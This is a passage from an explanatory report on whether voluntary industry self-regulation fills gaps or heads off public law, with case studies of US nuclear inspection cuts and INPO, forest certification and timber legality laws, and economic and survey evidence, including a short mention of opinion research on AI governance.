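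Some evidence also supports the officials. King's paper compared today's inspection hours with the 2,165 planned in 2000, which makes the programme look stable. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called this misleading because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. But that peak also means the NRC had already cut inspection hours by about a sixth, and plants continued to perform well. This does not show that they would do so after a further cut more than twice as large.

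Other critics worried that problems would be missed. An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", though the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the plan with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when regulators had let the plant's owner inspect itself. That comparison is exaggerated as long as the NRC keeps two inspectors at every American plant. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected more to Trump's orders as a whole, which he said had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC".

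The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026, with changes. The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection that checks whether owners find and fix their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but only every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. They cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed, also to once every three years, although Crowell and Marzano had both wanted to keep them annual. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), which records the decision, allows the NRC to restore inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance" but does not define how large a decline that would be.

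They also raised the threshold for documenting minor faults in public inspection reports. Owners must still correct these faults, but more of them will now appear only in the owner's internal system. Crowell noted that nobody yet knew how many. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency's public explanation, presents this as fewer documented findings "of very low safety significance". That is accurate, but the change also moves information from public files to private ones, much as relying on INPO's reports does.

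In April the commissioners also approved a change to the mock attacks that the NRC has long run to test plants' guards. By 2028 the NRC will phase out the drills it leads, and plant owners will then lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC justified the cuts by the owners' performance and did not formally give INPO any new duties. But Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that today's safety record is "possible because of what INPO does", and he has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's success has therefore become part of the case for less public inspection. In a sense this forestalls public regulation, although the pressure to cut came from the White House and Congress, not from INPO.

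Two commissioners saw the risk. Crowell wrote that INPO's work was complementary to NRC inspection and "not … a replacement" for it. He also recalled that before Three Mile Island, the regulator had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. Marzano wrote that the changes meant "greater reliance on licensees" (the plants' owners) and asked the NRC to reconsider its memorandum with INPO. The Commission agreed to do so, but only after an assessment due in December 2028, so inspections will have been smaller for well over two years before the agency reviews what it needs from INPO.

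Since then the NRC has had fewer people to do the work. Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). In a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the agency, questioned the combined effect of all the changes. They gave Nieh 15 days to explain, among other things, what decline in safety would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped.

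### Start-ups outside INPO

INPO's hold on the industry depends on every company with a working power reactor being a member, but that universal membership may not last. Camacho found in April 2026 that, of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

The others were mostly undecided. Oklo hoped to join within the year, and Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible. Aalo Atomics, which is developing very small reactors, said that INPO's methods raise questions for small reactors and that it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee them. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said start-ups are more likely to see INPO's advice as red tape because they want to make money and have never seen how that advice keeps a plant running.

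Jeff Place, an INPO executive, conceded part of Aalo's point, acknowledging that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors. He said it was inviting the newcomers to join an advisory committee that would help shape its support for them. He also gave a more favourable count, with 11 companies in INPO's supplier programme, including some established ones, confidentiality agreements signed with seven more, and talks begun with another five. He said these were most of the leading companies in the new market, and that many others were still years from generating electricity.

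That reply is fair for companies with only a design, but weaker for the pilot companies, which were trying to start reactors by 4 July 2026. They could also free ride on the safety record that INPO's members built over decades. A start-up with one small reactor has much less to lose from an accident than a utility with ten large ones.

Public oversight of these companies is still unsettled too. King's promise of at least two resident inspectors applies only to today's large reactors, and the NRC has yet to decide whether newer designs need any. The newcomers also don't need INPO's approval for their training, because accreditation is only one way to meet the 1993 rule. Miller's summary shows that NRC staff were preparing guidance in 2023 for judging programmes that INPO had not accredited, so the agency may have to assess the newcomers' training itself, a job it has largely left to INPO since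 the 1980s.

In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for reactor companies to move from federal pilots to commercial plants. A new rule lets them reuse test data from Energy Department and military projects when they apply for a licence, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, both in the pilot, supported the rule. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared it could bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still judge each application itself.

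Insurance may eventually bring the start-ups into INPO. Camacho notes that insurers already refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. But that pressure is strongest once a company has an expensive plant to insure, and a small test reactor can run before then.

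## Did forest certification fill the gap left by a missing treaty?

Forest certification filled a small part of the gap. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in 1993, a year after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to produce a forest treaty, and was meant to achieve some of a treaty's aims through the market. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, although the treaty's supporters had worried mainly about the tropics. Researchers have found more large animals in certified tropical forests than in similar uncertified ones, but usually little difference in how fast the forest disappears. Since 2008 the United States and the European Union have passed their own laws on imported timber, and a private certificate is not proof of compliance under any of them.

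### Why Rio produced no forest treaty

At their July 1990 summit in Houston, the G7 leaders called for a global forest agreement by 1992. Fires in the Amazon had made tropical deforestation a popular cause in their countries, and diplomats were already drafting conventions on climate and biodiversity for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio.

Tropical countries, led by Malaysia and India, objected that forests were national property, like oil fields, and not for the world to manage in common. They argued that industrial countries had cleared much of their own forest while they grew rich, and had caused most of the carbon pollution that tropical forests were now supposed to absorb. If industrial countries wanted Malaysia to leave its trees standing, they should pay for its lost income. Rich countries agreed that the text should cover all forests, including their own, but would not promise money on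 that scale.

The summit settled for a "non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles", which affirms each state's "sovereign and inalienable right" to use its forests. The statement set no targets and created no body to check what governments did. Talks continued in a UN panel from 1995, a second body from 1997 and the UN Forum on Forests from 2000. In 2007 they produced another text with "non-legally binding" in its title.

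### How campaigners built a private scheme

Environmental groups first tried to work through governments. In 1989 Friends of the Earth persuaded Britain to propose that the International Tropical Timber Organization, where producing and consuming countries meet, study labels for well-managed timber. Producing countries suspected a disguised boycott, and little came of the proposal. Boycotts also gave owners a reason to clear their forests, because land whose timber nobody would buy was worth more as a cattle ranch.

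Austria then passed a law in 1992 requiring labels on tropical timber, but dropped the requirement after Malaysia and Indonesia threatened to retaliate. It put some money into private certification instead, according to the sociologist Tim Bartley's *Institutional Emergence in an Era of Globalization* (2007). Governments can challenge another state's mandatory label as a trade barrier, but they can't challenge a shop's preference for labelled timber in the same way. Bartley concludes that trade rules pushed both campaigners and sympathetic governments towards a private scheme.

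The founders of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) included the conservation group WWF, American woodworkers who wanted tropical wood they could use with a clear conscience, and people from the Rainforest Alliance, which had been certifying forests since 1989. About 130 people from 26 countries held the founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. Governments cannot join the FSC. Its members are divided into three chambers, each with a third of the votes, and each chamber's votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

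The FSC is a fairly clear case of gap-filling. No forest law was close to passing, so there was none for the FSC to head off, and logging companies did not control the scheme the way chemical makers controlled Responsible Care. The FSC also avoided the disputes over sovereignty and funding that had sunk the treaty. A landowner who asked for a certificate was not surrendering any country's sovereignty, and buyers were supposed to provide the money by paying more for certified wood.

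### How a certificate works

The FSC's ten principles cover obeying the law, workers' rights, indigenous peoples' land, and forests of special conservation value, among other things. National groups turn these into detailed requirements that an auditor can check. Some requirements leave little room for interpretation. For example, the FSC for many years generally refused to certify a plantation on land that its owner had cleared of natural forest after 1994. In 2023 it moved that date to the end of 2020, provided companies repair some of the damage they did between the two dates.

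An independent certification company, accredited by a separate body, inspects the forest. The certificate lasts five years. Auditors visit every year and can suspend the certificate if the forestry company leaves a serious fault uncorrected.

The forest company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a customer. Accreditation is meant to prevent auditors from competing to be lenient, but outsiders have sometimes had to find the problems. In 2017 the FSC cut its ties with Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian company and one of the biggest timber buyers in Romania, after campaigners accused it of buying illegally cut wood. Greenpeace International, which had helped found the FSC, left in 2018, saying the scheme did not protect forests consistently.

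Certified wood also has to be tracked from the forest to the shop. Each company that processes or trades it needs its own "chain of custody" certificate, which requires the company to record what it buys and sells. Under one of the methods the FSC allows, a sawmill that buys 70 tonnes of certified logs and 30 tonnes of uncertified logs can mix them and sell 70% of its planks with a "Mix" label. The uncertified logs must pass a basic check that excludes, for instance, illegally cut wood. Buying a labelled plank therefore supports certified forestry, but the plank itself may come from an uncertified forest.

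Retailers created most of the demand for certified wood. The British do-it-yourself chain B&Q promised in 1991 to sell only wood from well-managed forests by the end of 1995, and WWF organised other British companies to do the same. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network picketed Home Depot's stores until, in August 1999, the company promised to favour certified wood. Retailers are a more practical target for campaigners than thousands of logging companies, because one retailer buys from many of them.

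This pressure has two limits. First, tropical countries use much of their timber at home or sell it to buyers who don't ask for a label. Second, the main cause of deforestation is the expansion of farmland, not logging, according to the European Commission's page *Regulation on deforestation-free products*. A certificate can improve how a company logs, but it gives nearby farmers no reason to keep any trees.

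### The rival scheme

Many forest owners disliked the FSC. Families in Finland, Germany or Austria who owned a few dozen hectares thought it had designed its rules for large companies and given environmental groups too much power over people who had managed the same woods for generations. In 1999 owners' associations from eleven European countries set up the Pan European Forest Certification scheme (PEFC), later renamed the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. PEFC approves national schemes that meet its criteria, rather than certifying forests under a single global standard, and it now covers more forest than the FSC.

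The American scheme it approved in 2005, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, began in the 1990s as a trade association's programme, much like Responsible Care. At first companies reported on themselves. Unlike the chemical makers, the American Forest & Paper Association expelled members that failed to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes, including Responsible Care, and found that the forestry programme had not attracted the more polluting firms, which it attributed to the expulsions.

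Competition seems to have made the industry's schemes stricter. They added outside audits, rules for tracing wood, and more outsiders on their governing boards. *Comparing forest certification schemes* (Overdevest, 2010) found that the American industry scheme had moved closer to the FSC as campaigners and buyers kept comparing the two. Government purchasing also helped. In 2004, advisers to the British government judged that PEFC and American industry certificates proved that wood was legal but not that it came from a sustainable forest. Both schemes wanted British public contracts, so they changed their rules, and their certificates soon qualified as proof of both.

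But competition also pushed the FSC to become easier to join. It allowed labels on products with only a share of certified wood, which paper and chipboard makers needed, and simplified its procedures for small forests. Those changes were sensible, since the label can't protect forests if producers can't use it, but they also made it harder to understand. Most shoppers probably don't know that the two schemes differ, so a company can often satisfy its customers with whichever certificate is cheaper.

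### Where the certified forests are

Certification grew quickly once retailers asked for it. The world's certified forest area doubled to about 150 million hectares between 2000 and 2003, according to *An Examination of Forest Certification Status among Logging Companies in Cameroon*. By the mid-2020s, FSC certificates covered roughly 160 million hectares and PEFC certificates almost 300 million. Many forests hold both certificates, so the combined area is closer to 360 million hectares, a little under a tenth of the world's forest. The FSC's total had been well over 200 million hectares until 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and both schemes stopped certifying Russian timber.

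More than four-fifths of the certified area is in Europe and North America. The tropics have about 45% of the world's forest but probably no more than a tenth of the certified area. A Swedish company that already replants, keeps good records and obeys a strict forestry law can qualify without changing much, while a Congolese one may have to start mapping its forest and hiring rangers. The companies that would have to change most therefore face the highest costs, which the price of certified wood often doesn't cover.

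### What certification changed in the forest

The best evidence that private rules can slow the loss of natural forest comes from Chile, where companies had been replacing it with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, studied three arrangements: the FSC, a Chilean scheme that PEFC recognises, and an agreement that campaigners won from timber companies after threatening their sales in the United States. The researchers compared changes in deforestation on participating properties with changes on similar properties that did not take part. Participation reduced deforestation by 2% to 23%, depending on the arrangement, and the more collaborative arrangements reduced it more than the more confrontational ones.

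*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) studied four logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, that the FSC certified between 2005 and 2007. It matched 67 villages in or overlapping those concessions with 33 similar villages in uncertified ones. Forest cover did about five percentage points better in the villages with certified concessions.

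That figure comes from an unusual calculation, in which each village's score is the forest it lost between 2000 and 2006 minus the forest it lost between 2006 and 2008. A certified village that goes from 80% forest to 70% and then to 66% scores 10 minus 4, or 6. If its uncertified match goes from 80% to 74% and then to 71%, it scores 6 minus 3, or 3, and the calculation attributes the three-point difference to certification.

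However, the first period is three times as long as the second. A village that loses one point of forest cover every year scores 6 minus 2, or 4, and a village that loses two points every year scores 12 minus 4, or 8, though neither has slowed its forest loss. The formula can therefore make the group that was losing forest faster look as if it improved more. Matching villages by slope, remoteness and poverty reduces the problem, but doesn't guarantee that both groups were losing forest at the same rate.

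The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 2.90 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly eleven points, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Four companies made the decisions for all 67 villages, so the effective sample is smaller than 67.

The same study found that certified villages had less air pollution, fewer respiratory infections and fewer malnourished people, and used less firewood. Certification had no significant effect on the number of forest fires, which makes the cleaner air harder to explain. Certification also increased the area of forest next to gaps in the canopy by about four square kilometres per village, probably because certified companies were still felling selected trees.

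Other studies found little or no effect on deforestation. Blackman, Goff and Rivera (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, tracked Mexican forests before and after certification and found no evidence that it reduced deforestation. Panlasigui and colleagues (2018) compared certified concessions, uncertified concessions and protected areas in Cameroon between 2000 and 2013, and found that certification made little difference in a region where concessions were losing little forest anyway. Rico-Straffon and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect in the Peruvian Amazon between 2002 and 2018.

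These disappointing results are partly due to what the researchers measured. Satellite images can show that a forest has become a field, but they usually can't show whether a logging company has dragged its logs carefully, paid its workers or kept poachers out. The best study of an outcome other than tree cover had much more encouraging results.

### Elephants and gorillas

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, placed 474 automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of the seven FSC-certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest, and ran the cameras in both at the same time, usually for two or three months. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 species.

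The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference was greatest among larger animals:

| Animals | How many times as often cameras recorded them in FSC concessions |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 |
| Critically endangered species | 2.7 |

Hunters prefer large animals, which also breed slowly, so this is the pattern one would expect if certified companies were keeping hunters out. The teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified forests. The FSC requires companies to take steps against hunting, such as closing old logging roads, stopping vehicles from carrying wild meat, selling workers other meat and paying for patrols. An auditor can check whether a road is closed much more easily than whether a company has made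 "ongoing" progress, the kind of wording Responsible Care used.

The study has no wildlife counts from before certification, so the certified companies may have had more wildlife to begin with, or may have been better run for reasons unrelated to the FSC. The sample of fourteen concessions is small, and the overall result is only just statistically significant. One certified company refused to let the researchers in. The cameras may also have photographed animals more often because the animals moved around more, not because there were more of them, although Zwerts and colleagues think movement alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

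The certified concessions might also be drawing animals from their neighbours. Forest elephants avoid places where people hunt them, and one elephant's range can cover several concessions. If elephants move from an uncertified concession to a certified one nearby, the cameras will record a large difference even though the region has the same number of elephants. Hunters might move the other way, which would exaggerate the gap further. Even so, a refuge from hunting is worth having, and this result is much clearer than any study has found for Responsible Care and pollution.

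### Why the results differ

Certification can only reduce deforestation that would otherwise have happened. Chilean companies were clearing natural forest, had buyers abroad who cared about it, and faced a rule that directly prohibited it. In Cameroon and much of the Peruvian Amazon, companies with logging concessions take a few valuable trees per hectare and leave the rest, so there was little clearing for certification to prevent. Hunting was a serious problem in the Congo Basin, and logging roads made it worse, but the companies controlled access to those roads, so certification could help reduce it.

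Comparisons of members with outsiders also depend on who joins. In Kalimantan, the certified villages were more isolated and had fewer people, less peat and shorter rivers, which made it harder to float illegal logs away. Their forests would probably have fared better than average even without a certificate. The FSC inspects a forest before certifying it, so joining is cheapest for companies that already meet most of the standard. In the American chemical industry, dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, partly because joining required so little. A simple comparison therefore makes Responsible Care look worse than it was and the FSC look better.

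A 2026 study of palm oil illustrates the same difficulty. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* examined plantation companies that had promised to stop clearing forest. Between 2001–2012 and 2018–2020, annual deforestation fell by 6.50 percentage points in their concessions and by 6.63 points in concessions whose owners had made no promise. Companies kept their commitments, but the commitments made no measurable difference, at least when the researchers classified concessions by owner. Classifying them by which mills bought their fruit also showed no significant effect, though that comparison was less reliable because deforestation trends in the two groups had differed beforehand.

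Local politics also affects the result. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals*, a review of ways to protect nature, found strong evidence that forest concessions of all kinds can help conservation when management is adequate and politics are supportive, but that their effect on deforestation varies. A certificate does less to protect forest where the government does not stop settlers from moving in along a company's roads.

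### Governments return to the forest

Some governments used the private scheme directly, delegating oversight to it. Guatemala made certification a condition of holding a logging concession in its Maya Biosphere Reserve, and Bolivia's 1996 forest law accepted certificates in place of government audits. In 2018 Gabon's president said that every logging concession would need FSC certification by 2022, a deadline the government later postponed.

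The large timber importers instead passed laws against illegal timber, which enforced the producing country's own rules rather than foreign ones. That made it hard for Malaysia to object on grounds of sovereignty.

| Public rule | In force | Main requirement | What a private certificate counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Lacey Act, as amended | 2008 | Bans trade in wood taken in breach of foreign law; importers declare species and country of harvest | No formal status, though it may help a company show that it took care |
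| Indonesia's timber legality system (SVLK) | From 2009; EU licences from 2016 | Loggers and exporters pass an audit of legality | No substitute; companies may hold both |
| EU Timber Regulation | 2013 | Bans illegal timber; importers assess the risk | One piece of evidence about risk |
| EU deforestation regulation | Due 30 December 2026 | Products must be legal and free of recent deforestation | One piece of evidence about risk |

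In 2008, Congress extended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to timber. American timber companies supported the change alongside environmental groups, because cheap illegal wood undercut their prices. Under the act, the guitar maker Gibson agreed in 2012 to pay $300,000 over ebony from Madagascar, and the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators agreed in 2015 to pay about $13 million over imports that included illegally cut oak from the Russian Far East. The FSC can withdraw its label from such a company but can't fine it or seize its wood.

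The EU combined its import rules with agreements in which exporting countries license their own legal timber. Indonesia issued the first licences in November 2016. According to *‘Glocalizing’ land-use and forest governance in the tropics*, holders of logging concessions have generally accepted the rules and costs of Indonesia's system and preferred it to voluntary schemes. One reason for the preference is that the system's auditors check legality, which is less than the FSC requires. About half of state forest concessions had the system's legality certificate in 2022. Some companies also buy FSC certification because foreign buyers know it better.

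Indonesia's commitment depended on its customers. In early 2020 the trade ministry stopped requiring exporters to show a legality document, but it restored the rule within months after protests that the change would endanger sales to Europe. The EU's own enforcement was weaker. A 2021 European Commission review of the Timber Regulation found that member states enforced it unevenly and that authorities struggled to prove that wood from a distant forest was illegal.

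### The EU deforestation regulation

The EU adopted a much broader law in 2023. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, so unlike forest certification it reaches the farming that causes most deforestation. The first company to sell one of these products in the EU must show that the product did not come from land cleared of forest after 31 December 2020 and that its producers obeyed local law. The company must normally also supply the land's coordinates. Even legally cut wood can therefore be unsaleable in the EU if it comes from land cleared after that date.

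The law does not yet apply to anyone. The EU postponed it in December 2024 and again a year later, when it said it wanted to reduce the burden on small companies and improve the computer system that companies must use, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*. As of early December 2026, large and medium companies must comply from 30 December, as must micro and small companies that the old Timber Regulation already covered. Other micro and small companies have until 30 June 2027.

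Enforcement may start unevenly. Each country sets its own penalties, which can include fines linked to turnover, confiscation and temporary trading bans, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025). The Irish government had published only the outline of a bill by August, with fines of up to €10 million or 4% of EU turnover, according to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The Irish tax authority has already written to affected businesses.

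The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation-free products* (2026) allows companies to use certificates as supporting evidence when they assess the risk that a product breaks the rules. But certified products get no "green lane" through the checks, and a company that relies on a certificate remains liable if its own checks were inadequate.

The Commission was cautious about certification schemes because its earlier studies had found that they varied in openness and enforcement, that fraud could enter the chain of custody, and that some private schemes lacked independent audits. It tells companies not to treat assurances from a scheme or its auditors as conclusive, and to consider the views of workers, smallholders and campaigners too. The mixing that the FSC and others allow is also a problem. If a sawmill blends certified logs with logs of unknown origin,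 nobody can give the coordinates where the wood in every plank was harvested, so the EU will not admit the product.

The EU treats a public licence more generously than FSC certification. Wood with an Indonesian export licence automatically counts as legal under the regulation, although the importer must still show that it is deforestation-free. The FSC's standard is stricter than Indonesia's, but the EU trusts the Indonesian licence because a government has signed an agreement and is answerable for it.

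Many companies still see certification schemes as a key part of complying with the law, according to ECOS (2026), an environmental group that follows standard-setting. At an August meeting whose notes the European Forest Institute (2026) published, the schemes asked authorities which evidence they would find credible and when they would want further checks. One importer may accept a plot of land that another rejects on the same evidence, because each applies its own test. The schemes can give every buyer the same maps and audits, but they can't decide for a buyer how much risk the law allows.

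### Did certification help or hinder public rules?

Political scientists Benjamin Cashore and Graeme Auld have mostly seen certification as a source of authority in its own right. In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), written with Deanna Newsom, they described the FSC as a system that gets its power from buyers rather than the state, and found that it gained the most support where companies depended on foreign customers, as in British Columbia. The FSC didn't need a treaty, and in their account it didn't displace one, because states had already failed to produce one.

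Cashore later became more interested in what private and public rules could do together. Cashore and Stone (2012), in *Can legality verification rescue global forest governance?*, argued that import laws could reach producers the FSC had never attracted. Such laws support a producing country's sovereignty and give its honest companies a reason to back enforcement. Certification helped make this practical because auditors and timber companies had spent years learning to trace wood across borders. Auld, Gulbrandsen and McDermott (2008), in *Certification Schemes and the Impacts on Forests and Forestry*, reviewed certification's direct effects and looked for wider ones, good and bad, on companies and governments that had never joined.

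Bartley is more doubtful. In *Transnational governance and the re-centered state* (2014), he argued that the timber laws had brought the state back to the centre of a field that many scholars thought private rules had taken over. He saw a drawback in this, because the new laws required wood to be legal, while the FSC had required forestry to be sustainable and fair. An exporter that can satisfy its customers with a legality licence has less reason to pay for a stricter audit. *Rules without Rights* (2018), on Indonesia and China, adds that private standards depend on the local state even when their founders hoped to bypass it. For example, an auditor can require a company to respect a village's land rights, but the requirement has little effect if the government has never recognised those rights.

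Certification probably did little to prevent a forest treaty, because the objections that had blocked one before the FSC existed were still in place. The United States and Brazil opposed a convention for their own reasons, and tropical countries wanted money that rich countries would not provide. The strongest reason to suspect certification is that it may have made campaigners less interested in a treaty. When Canada and the EU pushed for a convention again in 1997, many environmental groups opposed it, fearing that a weak text would legitimise logging. They already had the FSC, which may have made a bad treaty easier to turn down.

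## Do voluntary codes head off public law?

Voluntary codes sometimes head off public law, even when they aren't very demanding. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found in experiments that fairly modest company programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The public may not always lose as a result. In the best-known economic model, a code that prevents a law leaves everybody better off, but the model assumes that the people who stop pushing for the law know what the code achieves.

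Case histories rarely settle the question on their own, so much of the evidence comes from economic theory, surveys and other industries.

### Doing just enough

An industry can avoid a law without satisfying its critics, as long as they have too little to gain from a political campaign. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, for instance by cutting pollution. Consumers who would benefit from a law look at what the companies have done and decide whether to organise, which takes money and effort. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the balance of pressure determines how strict the law is. If they don't, there is no law.

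The companies can foresee this, so they offer the smallest restraint that will keep consumers from organising to lobby for a law, provided it costs them less than the law would. When this works, nobody spends anything on lobbying and both sides gain. The companies would not have offered the restraint unless it saved them money, and the consumers would have organised if they had expected to do better that way.

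The result depends on the assumptions that consumers know how much the companies' restraint is worth to them, that the people deciding whether to campaign are the same people the law would protect, and that companies can't relax their restraint once the threat of a law has passed.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more where the groups had more members. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, though places with many conservationists may also have had stricter state regulators. The finding doesn't show that companies' restraint prevented any laws.

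### An invented example

Suppose a law would cost a firm 10 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the firm's expected cost is 6. A voluntary code would cost the firm 3 and cut the chance of the law to 20%. With the code, the expected cost is 3 plus 20% of 10, which is 5, so the firm adopts the code.

Suppose the law would prevent 8 units of harm and the code alone would prevent 2. Without the code, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is 4.8 units. With the code, there is a 20% chance of preventing 8 units and an 80% chance of preventing 2, for an expected 3.2. The firm is better off by 1, while the public loses 1.6 units of expected protection.

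This seems to contradict the model only because the example assumed that the code cut the law's chances. In the model, the chances fall only when opponents decide that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. To include that decision, suppose that the law has a 20% chance of passing without a campaign and a 60% chance with one. The table gives the harm the public can expect to avoid, minus the cost of any campaign, in the same units.

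| | No campaign | Campaign that costs 3 | Campaign that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the code | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| With the code | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

If a campaign costs 3, the opponents will run one when there is no code, because 1.8 is more than 1.6. If the firm adopts the code, they won't, because 3.2 is more than 2.6. The public then ends up with 3.2 instead of 1.8, and the firm saves money, as Maxwell and colleagues predict. The code prevents less harm than the campaign would have, so the public gains only because it no longer pays for the campaign. A much weaker code would also stop the campaign. If it prevented slightly more than half a unit of harm, the public would end up with about 2.0, barely more than the 1.8 it gets with no code.

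If a campaign costs only 1, well-informed opponents will keep going despite the code, because they get 4.6 by continuing and 3.2 by stopping. The law's chances could then fall to 20% only if somebody misjudged the code. Legislators might think it stricter than it is, or donors might decide that the problem is solved. In that case, the public would get 3.2 instead of 3.8.

The main difference between the model and the simpler example is therefore whether the people who abandon the law understand what they are getting in return. Responsible Care's critics had little chance of understanding this, because in its early years only a consultant saw each company's scores.

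### Delay, and laws that were already dead

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added boycotts and the passage of time. In their model, a firm without an active regulator restrains itself to avoid or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. When a regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to keep the regulator away, while activists boycott it to bring the regulator in. In that case, the option of self-regulation helps the firm and hurts the activists. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model, but it also causes delays, which a one-off contest like Maxwell's leaves out. Forest campaigners had no world regulator to call on, so on this account they had little to lose by pressuring shops instead.

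A voluntary code can also appear because a law has failed, rather than cause the failure. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Economists had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead fall back on them as weak tools when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Someone who saw a voluntary scheme and no tax might then wrongly conclude that the scheme had prevented the tax. The same doubt applies to the chemical industry's 2002 security code.

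Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that heading off a law through self-regulation might sometimes benefit the public, since self-regulation can be cheaper to run. But they add that the benefits may be smaller than a law's and depend on firms making a real effort. They also note that scholars had rarely asked whether private schemes change what voters want.

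### What people want after hearing about a code

Malhotra and colleagues were an exception. They argued that modest private rules are a political strategy, a way for companies to influence government without lobbying it. Their experiments on environmental programmes studied voters, activists and officials because each group can create demand for a law. Voters elect legislators, activists organise campaigns and officials draft rules. All three groups became less inclined to seek tough government regulation when companies had a programme of their own, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

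That pattern is partly reasonable, because a law's power to cover unwilling firms matters less if every firm has joined the voluntary programme. But full membership doesn't make a modest programme any stricter. The pattern also fits the American record. Every reactor owner belongs to INPO, which helped hold off the training rule. Only about a tenth of chemical firms had joined Responsible Care by 1996, and it did not stop the accident rules.

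The experiments measured survey answers, not votes or bills. Outside a survey, critics publicise a code's weaknesses, as U.S. PIRG did with Responsible Care, and officials also have to deal with lobbyists, budgets and courts. The experiments are therefore good evidence that codes reduce demand for law, but weaker evidence of how often that changes what governments do.

Six experiments on climate policy support the idea that misjudgement matters. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) told participants about a "nudge" that would give households green electricity by default. Support for a carbon tax fell, but it held up when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The nudge was a government policy, not a company's code, but the participants seem to have made much the same mistake as the misinformed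 opponents in the invented example. If so, the remedy is to publish what a code actually achieves.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged invented policies whose features varied at random. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones, whether the AI was used in the workplace, in policing or in war. However, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference either way.

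The evidence on whether trust in AI companies weakens support for regulation is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in most of its models that people who trusted the industry were less supportive of both soft and strict rules, although the result depended on whether the model also included perceived risk. The seven-country study found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Even a clear correlation would be weak evidence that voluntary codes head off public law, because people who trust companies may never have wanted much regulation.

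### Does the state have to threaten?

If codes weaken the demand for law, they may also weaken the pressure on companies to follow them. Many political scientists think an industry will regulate itself properly only while the government credibly threatens to regulate it instead. They call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where "hierarchy" means the state's power to impose rules.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European paper and plastics industries. It found that the threat of legislation had made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had pre-empted the legislation, the threat faded and the companies carried out their promises under weak control. The two industries then performed differently because their market incentives differed.

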